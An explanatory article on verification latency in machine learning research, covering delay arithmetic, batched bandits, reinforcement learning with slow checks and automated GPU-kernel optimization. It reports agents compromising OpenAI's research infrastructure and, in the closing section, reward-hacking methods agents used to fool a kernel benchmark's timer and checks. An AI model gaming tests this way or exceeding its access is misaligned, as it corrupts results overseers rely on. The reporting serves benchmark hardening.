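# Verification latency in machine learning research: how long each research decision takes to check

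## What is verification latency, and what goes into it?

Verification latency is the time between a research decision and the first reliable evidence of whether it worked. In machine learning, it can range from minutes to years. A programmer who rewrites a small program for a graphics chip learns within minutes whether the new version runs faster. A team that settles on a recipe for a large language model waits weeks or months to see the finished model, and a group that commits to a new line of research may wait years to learn whether it worked.

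Verification latency matters more now that AI systems do part of the research. OpenAI uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, to write code and run experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor. But a training run takes the same time whether a person or an agent launches it. The length of the checks therefore affects how fast recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, can proceed.

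Verification latency already has a settled meaning in the study of data streams, where a model makes predictions about inputs as they arrive and gets the right answers later. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as V = T(y) − T(x), the time when the true label y arrives minus the time when the input x arrived. For example, a lender finds out about a default months after granting the loan (*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, 2026). In research, the decision takes the place of the input and the observation takes the place of the label. Other papers use different names for much the same thing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses "feedback latency", which runs from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital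 investment, and *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) uses "feedback information loop". Toby Ord's "generation time" is a larger quantity, the time one whole pass around a self-improvement loop takes.

### The steps of building a language model

A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or a fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts. SmolLM3 is a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 11 trillion tokens. It is far smaller than the leading commercial models, but its development is unusually well documented. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) includes the developers' timings and mistakes.

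At the lowest level, researchers decide which version of a kernel's code to use. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the calculation in AI.

Next, developers use small training runs to choose an architecture (the layout of the model's calculations), a mix of training data, and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). A hyperparameter sweep is a set of runs that differ only in these settings. Developers compare runs by validation loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text held out of training (lower is better), and by performance on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Often a small run is a proxy experiment, meaning that developers use its result to predict the result of a larger or longer run.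 Hugging Face ran more than 100 small tests for SmolLM3.

Then the team commits its whole recipe to pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. SmolLM3 took 30 days on 384 GPUs. Around the time of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, large runs often took up to 90 days, according to a comment from Epoch AI, a research group, on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because hardware and methods keep improving in the meantime.

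Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable one through later stages of training, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers choose the training examples and method. Dividing training into pretraining and post-training is a simplification, as Epoch AI's _Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) points out. For example, SmolLM3's developers changed its data mix twice during pretraining and then trained it further on long texts.

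Researchers choose a research direction, meaning which ideas to pursue, before they make any of these other decisions, and the result of that choice is the last to arrive. Hugging Face says that good architectures and training setups take years of iteration across many organizations.

| Step | Decision | Observation that settles it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Which version of a GPU program to use | Correct output and a lower measured running time | 2 to 30 minutes (Rozanov and colleagues) |
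| Short training run | Code and settings for a small model | Score on held-out data | 2 minutes to 1 hour (Rozanov and colleagues) |
| Post-training | Examples and training method | Benchmark scores averaged over many answers, and people trying the model | About a day for a first version, on an optimistic estimate (Hugging Face) |
| Proxy experiment for pretraining | Architecture, data mix, hyperparameters | Loss and benchmark scores against an unchanged baseline | About a day and a half for a 1-billion-parameter model (Hugging Face) |
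| Pretraining run | The whole recipe | Benchmark scores of the finished model | 30 days for SmolLM3 (Hugging Face), up to 90 days for larger models |
| Research direction | Which ideas to pursue | Whether later models that use the idea are better for it | Years |

### What the delay consists of

Most of the figures in the table are running times, so they understate how long a researcher waits. Rozanov and colleagues, for instance, divide their loop into producing a candidate, checking it and using the result, but count only the checking time, because it depends on the problem and not on the method.

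Researchers often have to wait for hardware before an experiment can start. OpenAI calls compute, or processing capacity, a limiting factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Service shutdowns can also cause delays. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning activity fell sharply while teams rearranged their work under new restrictions, and results due that week came late regardless of how long the experiments took to run.

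Verification latency also includes the time it takes to build the test, which can mean writing an evaluation as well as the code for the change. Hugging Face's team admits that it rushed into post-training before implementing many of its evaluations. RULER, a benchmark for how well a model handles long texts, became available only a few days before the release, so the team could not use it to check any post-training decision before then, even if the training had finished much earlier.

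When people think of verification latency, they usually think of the time spent running the test. For a kernel, this means compiling the code, executing it and profiling it (measuring where the time goes). For a training run, the time is roughly the number of tokens divided by the processing speed. Hugging Face's standard proxy experiment trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, using eight GPUs that each process 42,000 tokens a second. This takes about a day and a half, or about three days if a fault halves the speed.

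One run may not be enough to check a decision, because two runs of the same recipe that start from different random numbers end with somewhat different scores, and a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Hugging Face switched from one long-text benchmark, HELMET, to another, RULER, because HELMET scores varied too much between otherwise identical runs. In post-training, it averaged over 64 answers to each of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition and 16 answers to each problem in a programming benchmark. How much time repetition adds depends on the hardware. Five repeats of a day-and-a-half run take more than a week on one machine and a day and a half on five. Teams also accept more noise to get quicker results, as Hugging Face did when it scored its small runs on only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks.

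Interpretation is the hardest part to predict. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that the time it takes depends on how novel the result is, what evidence exists, how expert the researcher is and how much depends on being right. About 1 trillion tokens into SmolLM3's main training run, for example, the loss curve looked fine and the benchmark scores were still rising, but the model was doing worse than SmolLM2, an older model with little more than half as many parameters, had done at the same point. The team could see this only because it had kept intermediate copies of SmolLM2. It suspected tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model's calculations across several GPUs, because this was one of the few components it hadn't tested separately. The team trained a small model with and without tensor parallelism, saw the gap again, and found that the GPUs were all using the same random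 numbers to initialize their shares of the model. It fixed the problem within a day of noticing it and started the run over.

### A delay belongs to a claim

The table gives one delay for each step, which is slightly inaccurate because the time needed to check a decision depends on what one claims about it. For example, the claim "this kernel is faster than the old one on this chip" takes only a few minutes to check, because the test runs that exact kernel on that exact chip.

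A researcher can also begin with a short test of the claim "this architecture is better at frontier scale", that is, in models as large as the most capable ones of the day. But the test can settle only a narrower claim, for example that the architecture lowered the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model after 45 billion tokens. It doesn't establish whether the gain persists in a much larger model, which is the question of scale transfer. Kimi K2 is a Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Its developers ran some of their tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, half a billion of them active. A good score on the small model is evidence about the large one only under the further assumption that the result carries over to the larger scale.

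The delay can depend on the result of the test. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can be confidently ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps needs a longer test before it can be relied on. A day and a half of testing may therefore be enough only if the idea fails. The tensor parallelism fault shows how much longer a test may need to be. The team had used the same technique in trial runs of the 3-billion-parameter model over 100 billion tokens, and the results had made sense, but the problem became visible at ten times that length.

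A quick check can also test the wrong claim. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because encyclopedia text is easier to predict, but it may not be more capable. Comparing the losses quickly confirms that the Wikipedia data lowers the loss, but not that it makes a better model.

Some claims are never checked against an observation. Gomes and colleagues assign an infinite latency to inputs whose labels never arrive. This often happens in research. When a team drops an idea after a poor small test, it usually won't train a large model to find out whether the idea would have worked there. Similarly, a lender who refuses an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

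### Cost, working time and noise

Delay is different from cost. SmolLM3's main run lasted about 20 times as long as the standard proxy experiment but used more than 900 times as many GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour). Adding GPUs can shorten a run without changing its cost much. The slowest check also doesn't have to use most of the budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run as the last step in a long and expensive exploration. SmolLM3 is an exception, with 63% of its GPU-hours in the main run, though its tests and debugging still used more than half as many GPU-hours as that run.

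Catalini and colleagues combine cost and latency. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the feedback latency and divided by the expert's experience. They include the full latency because whoever vouches for an outcome carries the risk until the true result is known, even if the active checking took an afternoon. This makes sense for pricing liability. But cost and latency are better kept separate for a research loop, the repeated sequence of proposing a change, testing it, reading the result and choosing the next change, because a richer laboratory can buy more tests at once and still have to wait for each one.

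Verification latency is also separate from human working time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled person. OpenAI sorts its agents' research tasks in a similar way. A task that takes a person a long time can be quick to check, and a short task can be slow to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives an example of each. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes almost no time, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Pretraining is closer to the diet example. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, given enough compute, but they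 would still have to wait for the run to finish.

Wei's larger point is that AI is easy to train on a task to the extent that solutions are easy to verify. He breaks this "verifier's law" into five conditions:

- people agree on what a good solution is (objective truth);
- a check takes a few seconds (fast);
- many checks can run at once (scalable);
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution (low noise);
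- solutions can be ranked, and do not merely pass or fail (continuous reward).

Speed is one of Wei's five conditions, and the threshold is strict, at a few seconds. Even the kernel row of the table misses it, although kernel work does well on the other four conditions. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, also treats verifiability as the best predictor of what AI will learn to do. His conditions, which Willison (2025) quotes, are that one can start a task afresh, make many attempts and reward the results, so speed matters only because it affects the number of attempts. Wei adds that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases can make a task easier to verify, because each later check is then quick. This moves the work into building the test, which a team does only once.

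"Low noise" in Wei's list covers two problems. One is random variation between runs, which researchers can reduce by repeating the runs, though this takes more time or hardware. The other is a mismatch between the measure and the goal, as with the low loss on Wikipedia, and repeating the measurement does not reduce it.

Objective checks also tend to be fast, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of either property. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that running experiments is well instrumented, while independent signal is scarcest for deciding what is worth studying and whether a result is real. A kernel can be checked quickly and objectively. If agents turn out to be good at writing kernels and poor at choosing research directions, the long wait to check a direction is only one possible reason, because a direction also lacks an objective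 check.

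## How does a longer wait limit what a search can learn?

The longer a check takes, the fewer attempts a team can check in a given time. Rozanov and colleagues therefore argue that AI methods relying only on data and computing power will eventually hit a fundamental limit as feedback gets slower, which they call the FIL (feedback information loop) hypothesis. They are responding to the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that use more computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge. In their view, most of the successes behind this lesson came on problems with almost instant feedback, such as board games.

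The delay is again only the time the check takes. Once the result arrives, the AI system can add it to the next prompt or use it to update the model's parameters.

### How many tests fit in a month

Suppose a team has a time budget B, each check takes a time τ, and k checks can run at once. The number of tests the team can complete is

M = kB/τ.

If each candidate has the same independent probability p of being good enough, the chance that all M of them fail is (1 − p)^M, so the chance of at least one success is

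P = 1 − (1 − p)^M.

For example, take a team that runs one test at a time for 30 days, and assume that 1 in 1,000 of its ideas works:

| Time per check | Tests in 30 days | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8,640 | 99.98% |
| 3 hours | 240 | 21% |
| 3 weeks | 1 | 0.1% |

The ideas are equally good in all three rows. To match the first row, the team would need about 1 in 28 of its ideas to work if each check took 3 hours. If a check took 3 weeks, the team would have to be almost certain that its idea would work before testing it.

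This is why Rozanov and colleagues recommend raising p when M is small. They suggest using expert knowledge, for example to split a task into stages and search only among candidates that have passed the earlier ones. A stage can also take less time to check than the whole task. For example, a program that fails to compile doesn't need to be timed.

The formula assumes that the check is never wrong. If a 5-minute check passes 1% of bad candidates, 8,640 tests produce about 9 real successes and 86 false ones, and the team still has to tell them apart.

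### Parallel tests and rounds

The formula also treats running tests in parallel as equivalent to running them faster. A team that can run 36 of the 3-hour tests at once completes 8,640 in 30 days, and its chance of success returns to 99.98%. This result depends on the assumption that every candidate is an independent guess. In practice, researchers use the result of one test to choose the next, which they can't do when the tests run at the same time. A round is one pass through the research loop whose result the team knows before it chooses the next change. A budget allows at most B/τ rounds, however many machines the team has.

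Suppose a setting has 1,000 possible values, and each test shows whether the right value is above or below a chosen point. A researcher who runs one test at a time can halve the range with each test and needs 10 tests. If all the tests have to run at once, the researcher needs 999. Two rounds require 62 tests, 31 to narrow the range to about 31 values and another 31 to find the right one.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, made a similar comparison with real experiments. They asked GPT-5 for ideas to improve the training of a small language model, trained a model with each idea for 25 minutes, and measured its validation loss. One method sampled up to 240 ideas independently and kept the best, which is the situation the formula describes. The other used three rounds of 80 ideas, and before each new round they gave GPT-5 earlier ideas and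 their results. The two methods performed about equally at first, but from the second round on, the one that used earlier results was clearly ahead for the same number of tests. This was a single comparison with one model, and extra rounds don't always help. In longer searches, Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet tended to stop improving early.

Parallel tests also need hardware, and large runs leave little of it free. The 384 GPUs that trained SmolLM3 could instead run 48 of Hugging Face's standard proxy experiments at a time. In the 30 days the main run took, they could complete 20 rounds, or 960 tests, while the main run is a single test. If each proxy test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 960 is 62%. Testing 960 full recipes in parallel would take about 370,000 GPUs, and because the tests would all run at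 once, the team still couldn't use what it learned from one recipe to improve another.

### How much a delay has to cost

Theorists study how delay affects learning with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not choosing the best option every time. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that the effect of a delay on regret depends on whether the rewards are stable.

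If each option's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, a delay adds to the regret but doesn't multiply it. For each option, the extra regret is at most its shortfall from the best option times the largest number of its results the learner is awaiting at once. The proof relies on results for the same option being interchangeable. The learner can keep choosing an option until any result for it arrives and store surplus results for later, so an ordinary algorithm can run on these results as if there were no delay.

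A laboratory with room for 504 tests at once could start a test every hour and wait three weeks for each result. In a 30-day project, it would choose 504 of its 720 tests before seeing any results. Over ten years, those 504 would be less than 1% of about 88,000 tests. A three-week delay is therefore much worse for a short project than for a long one.

If payoffs can change arbitrarily over time, an old result may be a poor guide to the present. For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary algorithm, each of which waits for its last result before choosing again. A constant delay of d steps requires d + 1 copies, and each learns from only a fraction of the trials, which typically multiplies the regret by √(d + 1). They couldn't prove that such a large increase was necessary in bandit problems, and *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) shows that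 it isn't. With K options and T trials, the best achievable regret is of order √((K + d)T), leaving out logarithmic factors. With 10 options and a delay of 90 steps, that is about 3 times the regret without delay, compared with 9.5 times under the earlier bound.

The best optimizer for a fixed training setup is unlikely to change while researchers wait for a result, but the best research direction may change in that time.

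Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, asked how few rounds a learner can get by with. Their main example is a clinical trial, where doctors treat a group of patients, wait for the outcomes and then plan the next group. The learner has two options and tries both equally often in each batch. If one is clearly ahead at the end of a batch, the learner uses it from then on. If not, it runs another, usually larger, batch, and before the last batch it just picks whichever option has done better so far. With m batches and T trials, the worst-case regret grows roughly as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−m))). For a million trials, without constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

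| Batches | Order of the regret | Value for a million trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| No limit | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

A third batch removes most of the avoidable loss. For T trials, about log₂ log T batches, or roughly four for a million trials, are enough to reach the same order of regret as a learner that sees every result immediately. Perchet and colleagues prove that no other method with the same number of batches can do much better. In one of their examples, a medical study needs a six-month follow-up for each batch. It would take a year and a half with their batch sizes, but up to 28 years with a standard algorithm that can use as many as 56 batches.

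Regret counts every poor choice, but a research team often cares only about ending up with the best option. For this goal, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification*, give a method that needs three batches on average, and as few trials as any method, in the limit as the allowed probability of error goes to zero. For a fixed probability of error, the number of batches grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two best options. If the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.0001, the number of batches grows about fourfold, while the number of trials can grow about a millionfold. Telling two nearly equal options apart therefore mainly requires more trials, which can run in parallel.

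These results suggest that long waits do little harm when a search chooses from a fixed list. A search may need more rounds when each result determines where to look next. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski, 2018) examines how to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of n variables that can have sharp creases. With fewer than about n^(1/3) rounds, making any polynomial number of queries in n per round gives no better convergence rate than making one query per round.

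Research involves both kinds of problem. A team choosing the best of six known optimizers has a fixed list and may need only two or three rounds. A team developing a new architecture thinks of many of its options only after seeing why earlier ones failed, so having few rounds hurts it more.

### Reinforcement learning needs many more checks

In a search for one good solution, a single success is enough. Reinforcement learning is meant to change the model so that its later attempts are better, and each checked attempt usually changes the parameters only slightly. Rozanov and colleagues count about 4.9 million games for AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go, about 5 million checkable problems for the language model DeepSeek-R1, and about 80 million formal problems for AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs. In all three cases, feedback took less than a second. They take a million checks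 as a low estimate of what such training needs, and a thousand as an idealistic one, and calculate how long the checks would take one after another:

| Time per check | 1,000 checks | 1 million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 694 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,738 years |
| 1 week | 19 years | 19,165 years |

Besides the kernel and machine learning tasks in the previous section, they give typical delays of about 5 minutes for a change to an operating system's kernel (its core program, unrelated to GPU kernels), an hour to several weeks for a chemical synthesis, and less than a day to several months for language model research. Simulating the check could save time, but they point out that a learned simulator needs real results to train on and that its predictions may not match reality.

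The table overstates the wait when checks can run in parallel, as is common in reinforcement learning. A million hour-long checks would take 114 years one at a time, but 42 days if a thousand ran at once. A model that already knows a lot may also need far fewer than a million examples. Rozanov and colleagues themselves mention a model that did very well at competition mathematics after training on 817 curated examples. They object that it went through the examples 15 times, for more than 12,000 training steps, but the examples don't need to be checked again on each pass. Reinforcement learning has also worked for GPU kernels, where *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports results that compete with, and often beat, those of compilers.

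Si and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their 25-minute training task. In each epoch, a model with 30 billion parameters proposed 128 ideas, which ran in parallel on 1,024 GPUs. The reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, or zero if the experiment failed. After 68 epochs, or about 8,700 proposed experiments, the average reward had risen from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each epoch showed no clear upward trend. The model had mostly learned to propose simple ideas that ran without errors. Two such ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end. The wait for results probably didn't cause this loss of variety, since reinforcement learning can also reduce variety on problems that are much faster to check.

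The experiment's 68 rounds of 25 minutes add up to about 28 hours. If each test took a day and a half, like Hugging Face's proxy experiments, the same training would take more than three months. With three-week tests, it would take almost four years, even with enough hardware to run 128 tests at once.

Delay can also distort what a model learns. To save time, many training systems run attempts on several machines and update the model as results come in. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, point out that this favors quick attempts. If a model is equally likely to propose a 1-minute program and a 10-minute program, it gets about ten times as many updates from the quick one. Slow programs are also more likely to time out and receive no reward. In one text classification task, the model settled on a simple method that ran in less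 than a second, although slower methods scored higher.

They correct for this by multiplying each update by the time the attempt took, which cancels out the difference in frequency. They also gave partial credit to programs that fail late, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 12 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark based on data science competitions. Training took one to three days per task. The trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had no such training, by an average of 22%.

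Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead reduce the reward according to how long each attempt takes. The adjusted reward is r − ρδ, where r is the ordinary reward, δ is the time the attempt took, and ρ is an estimate of how much reward a good policy earns per unit of time. A slow experiment is therefore worth running only if it earns more than the model could have earned elsewhere in the same time. Because a program that crashes on its first line takes almost no time, this adjustment could encourage the model to fail immediately, so they count every failed program as having used the full time limit and add a penalty. With the same time budget, their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 19.2% on MLE-Bench tasks, leaving out the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. Adjusting for time makes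 sense when the reward captures everything the experiment is for. Otherwise, the model may learn to avoid slow experiments that would have been informative.

Another option is to shorten the check. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each, which cut the time per step by a factor of more than 13. Models trained on these tasks won 20% to 67% more medals on a set of real MLE-Bench competitions than models trained only to imitate examples. Checks during training can therefore be much shorter than checks in the work the model is being trained for, as long as the skill carries over.

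### Does the KernelBench experiment test the hypothesis?

Rozanov and colleagues tested their own method on 100 problems from KernelBench, a benchmark in which a language model writes GPU kernels to replace standard operations from PyTorch, a machine learning library. In the baseline, the model gets feedback on its last attempt and tries again. Their method keeps everything else the same but adds expert guidance in stages. The kernel first has to compile, then run, then give the right output, then match PyTorch's speed, and finally run twice as fast. The prompt tells the model which stage it failed and asks it to concentrate on that. The table gives the share of problems solved without and with this guidance, for five of the models:

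| Model | Compiles | Correct | Correct and at least as fast as PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 | 38% → 69% | 9% → 14% | 5% → 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28% → 57% | 9% → 20% | 5% → 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53% → 63% | 21% → 33% | 4% → 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40% → 53% | 2% → 12% | 0% → 3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 60% → 63% | 22% → 23% | 5% → 1% |

The guidance clearly helps most of these models write code that compiles and gives the right output, but the share of correct kernels from Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, fell from 5% to 2%. The gains in speed are small, and only the gain for Qwen3-30B-A3B is statistically significant.

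The last two rows compare a general model with a version that had more training on code. Guidance made little difference to the coding model, and Rozanov and colleagues take this as a sign that expert knowledge matters most when data is scarce. But the coding model without guidance solved 22% of the problems, almost twice as many as the general model with guidance. On this task, more data helped more than expert knowledge, which is consistent with the bitter lesson.

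The experiment doesn't test the main hypothesis, because the delay never varies. Every check takes minutes, while the hypothesis is about what happens as delays grow to hours and weeks. The paper acknowledges that its delays are far shorter than those it expects in future scientific work, and describes the results only as consistent with the hypothesis. The results show that guidance can help when feedback takes minutes, but it might help just as much when feedback is instant.

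A better experiment could limit the number of attempts directly instead of imposing long waits, because in the formula a longer delay matters only by reducing that number. For example, it could give both methods 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts at each problem. If the hypothesis is right, expert guidance should help most with 10 attempts and less as the number grows.

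## What can automation do when a check takes seconds or minutes?

AI systems can now do much of the work of speeding up code that used to take specialist programmers weeks or months. GPU kernels are the main example.

### How to check a kernel

SOL-ExecBench is a set of 235 kernel problems that the chipmaker NVIDIA took from 124 AI models. The paper *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes its harness, the software that tests each submission.

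The harness first compiles the kernel and runs it in a separate process, so that a faulty kernel can't affect later tests. It then gives the kernel and a trusted PyTorch program the same random inputs and compares their outputs. The outputs rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and a faster kernel may add them in a different order, so the harness accepts small differences. For most problems, Lin and colleagues set the limit on these differences by running the trusted program repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin.

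Next, the harness times the kernel. The first few runs are often slow because the GPU is still loading code and setting aside memory, so the harness does 10 warm-up runs before it times 50 more. It does this three times and reports the mean. Before each timed run, it clears the GPU's cache (a small, fast memory) and copies the inputs to new addresses, so that the kernel can't benefit from data left over from the last run. It also fixes the GPU's clock speed and times only one kernel at a time on each GPU.

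If single runs vary by about 5%, the mean of 150 independent runs varies by about 0.4%, which is small enough to detect a 2% gain. Some harnesses use the median instead, because a few unusually slow runs hardly affect it.

NVIDIA calculates that no kernel can solve one SOL-ExecBench problem, taken from the language model Jamba-Reasoning-3B, in less than about 0.06 milliseconds on a B200 GPU. At that speed, all the warm-up and timed runs would take about 11 milliseconds for one input size, or less than 0.2 seconds for 16. Rozanov and colleagues put the whole check at 2 to 30 minutes. The rest of the time goes to compiling the code, starting a new process, running the trusted program and comparing outputs several times, and sometimes waiting for a free GPU. A kernel that hangs can also use up the harness's full five-minute limit.

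Timing fewer runs would therefore save almost no time. Stopping at the first failure and spreading the candidates over many GPUs help more. NVIDIA's harness also prepares the trusted program's outputs and timings separately, so it doesn't repeat that work for every candidate. Searching only among changes that can't affect the output removes the need to compare outputs.

### From AlphaEvolve to agent teams

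Google DeepMind took this last approach with AlphaEvolve, a coding agent it introduced in 2025. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a program. It tests each new version automatically and bases later proposals on the versions that scored best.

One of AlphaEvolve's first tasks was to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. A chip can't hold large matrices in its fastest memory, so the kernel multiplies them in smaller blocks, called tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose it. Changing the tile size doesn't change what the kernel calculates, so AlphaEvolve only had to measure speed. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half for the search and kept the other half to test the result.

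The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding it took days of automated experiments, compared with several months of engineering for earlier work of this kind. AlphaEvolve also sped up attention, a central operation in language models, by 32% on a GPU.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

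Meta uses a similar system for the models that select ads and recommendations. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that the system's kernels are competitive with those of human experts and take hours instead of weeks to develop.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) found that even with quick feedback, ordinary coding agents can improve a kernel rapidly at first but then stop well short of the speed of expert code. It adds a supervising agent that works out why progress has stopped and changes the other agents' roles. With the same token budget, this team did better than strong coding agents on four kernel tasks. With a larger budget, it wrote a kernel that was 1.21 times as fast, on average over 47 workloads, as the one in FlashInfer, a library that companies use to run language models. The researchers ran each main setting only twice, so the size of the team's advantage over other agents is uncertain.

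*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a kernel-writing contest in which people supervised the agents. People set the goal, built the tests and decided which results to accept, while agents wrote the kernels, interpreted the measurements and suggested further experiments. When progress stopped, people switched between GPT and Claude models or had agents debate each other.

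### Anthropic's speed test

The AI company Anthropic has repeatedly given its Claude models the same task, which makes it possible to measure progress over time. Each model gets code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, without a GPU. It has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the average speedup for four models. The last column is 1 divided by the speedup:

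| Model | Date | Average speedup | Share of the original running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× | 1.9% |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speedup. Claude models went from below this level to far above it in six months. The comparison doesn't show how much a person could speed up the code given a week. A later model, Claude Mythos 5, reached 69.61×, according to Data Science Dojo.

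These numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speedups. They can also make later progress look larger than it is. Going from 30× to 52× saves only another 1.4% of the original running time, although it cuts the 30× version's running time by 42%.

By September 2026, models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills. Anthropic didn't run these tests on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and relied more on how the model performed in its staff's daily work.

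### Why the measured gain is almost the whole payoff

A faster kernel produces the same output as the old one, apart from small rounding differences, so a model trained with it should turn out about equally good. Researchers can therefore check whether the gain is real without training a model. In contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, they have to train one, because a change can speed up each training step but reduce how much the model learns from it.

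A kernel that runs 20% faster in a test on a given chip, with matrices of a given shape, should also be about 20% faster wherever a model uses that chip and shape. A larger model may use different shapes, but timing the kernel on those takes minutes and doesn't require training the model. A good general rule can make even this step unnecessary. AlphaEvolve's rule for tile sizes, for example, is meant to work for any shape, so Google tested it on shapes left out of the search.

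Sometimes a quick simulation is enough. AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, and Google tested it in a simulator using records of past workloads. After Google introduced the rule across all its data centers, measurements confirmed the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

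A kernel can do worse in a real model than in a test. A real model may leave a kernel's inputs in the cache, while NVIDIA's harness always clears the cache. A kernel may also be faster because it uses more memory, which can be a problem if the rest of the model needs that memory. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 28% of the correct kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used more memory at their peak than the PyTorch versions. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) therefore tests kernels inside the complete software that runs a model.

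### Kernels that cheat

A fast check lets an agent try many candidates, including ones that exploit a flaw in the check. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. When Lin and colleagues had agents optimize the SOL-ExecBench problems, they rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for this reason. The four most common methods were:

| Method | Share of all submissions | Repair |
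|---|---|---|
| Calculate with less precise numbers, then convert the result back | 6.4% | Allow smaller errors in the output |
| Replace the function that measures time | 3.3% | Check that the timing functions are still the original ones |
| Do the work in a GPU queue that the timer doesn't cover | 2.5% | Forbid extra queues |
| Save the correct output and return it during the timed runs | 1.6% | Change the inputs' memory addresses before every run |

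The extra-queue method works because a GPU can keep calculating after the main program has moved on. The timer stops when the main queue is empty, so it measures little more than the time it takes to launch the work. By the time the harness compares the outputs, the GPU has finished and the answer is correct. RealisticTritonBench guards against timer tampering by running the timing and accuracy tests in separate processes that the kernel can't reach.

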